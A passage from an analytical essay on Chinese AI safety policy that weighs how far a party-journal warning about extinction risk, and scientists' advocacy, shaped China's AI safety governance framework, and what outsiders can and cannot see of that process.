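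jacquesthibs also reports a more sceptical reading, that the journal was expressing its own view and not announcing a new policy. The essay does not call for slower development. The warning takes up one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and much of the rest of the essay is about poorer countries' access to AI and unnamed states that restrict exports. Qing Yuan would start practical cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The timing also suggests a diplomatic purpose, because Xi and Donald Trump met three days later and discussed AI.

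Other official signals were mixed. In June, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), which *Qiushi*'s website republished from another party journal, had described panic about machines replacing people as confusion and AI as a tool without a will of its own. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing had also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. The party can accept that the danger exists and still reject a slowdown without contradicting itself, especially if its competitors propose the slowdown. The essay is therefore good evidence that the party now allows people to discuss extinction in its name, but weak evidence that officials will restrict any developer because of that risk.

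### What outsiders cannot see

China has few public records like the dated drafts in Brussels or Anthropic's letter in California, which let outsiders trace how ideas reached legislation. Outsiders can compare published Chinese texts and their dates, but they rarely see earlier drafts or internal memos, or learn what a scientist told a minister. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two research bodies that helped write the latest framework and refers to the other contributors only as institutes and companies, so outsiders cannot tell which of them wrote the clause about shutdown.

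Testimony is also weaker evidence in China. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews but still found CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government unclear. Its leaders' claim to have official support is credible, but they benefit abroad from seeming close to power. Someone who had argued against them inside a ministry would have little reason to tell a foreign researcher.

Leaders may also influence what scientists say. The state appoints these advisers and can stop listening to them, so scientists may speak more openly about catastrophe once leaders have shown that the subject is safe. Gao's 2021 paper, however, came two years before Xi's initiative, so the initiative can't have prompted it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international talks, which would also explain why China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Geopolitechs'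 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly revisions as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to stay influential.

Chinese scientists held these views early, had access to officials and used language that later became official. They probably helped to put loss of control into the framework. Nobody can yet show that they changed what the leadership believes or what a Chinese company must do. The promised AI law may provide better evidence. The legislature usually publishes bills for comment, so readers could compare the bill's clauses with the scholars' drafts and with each later version.
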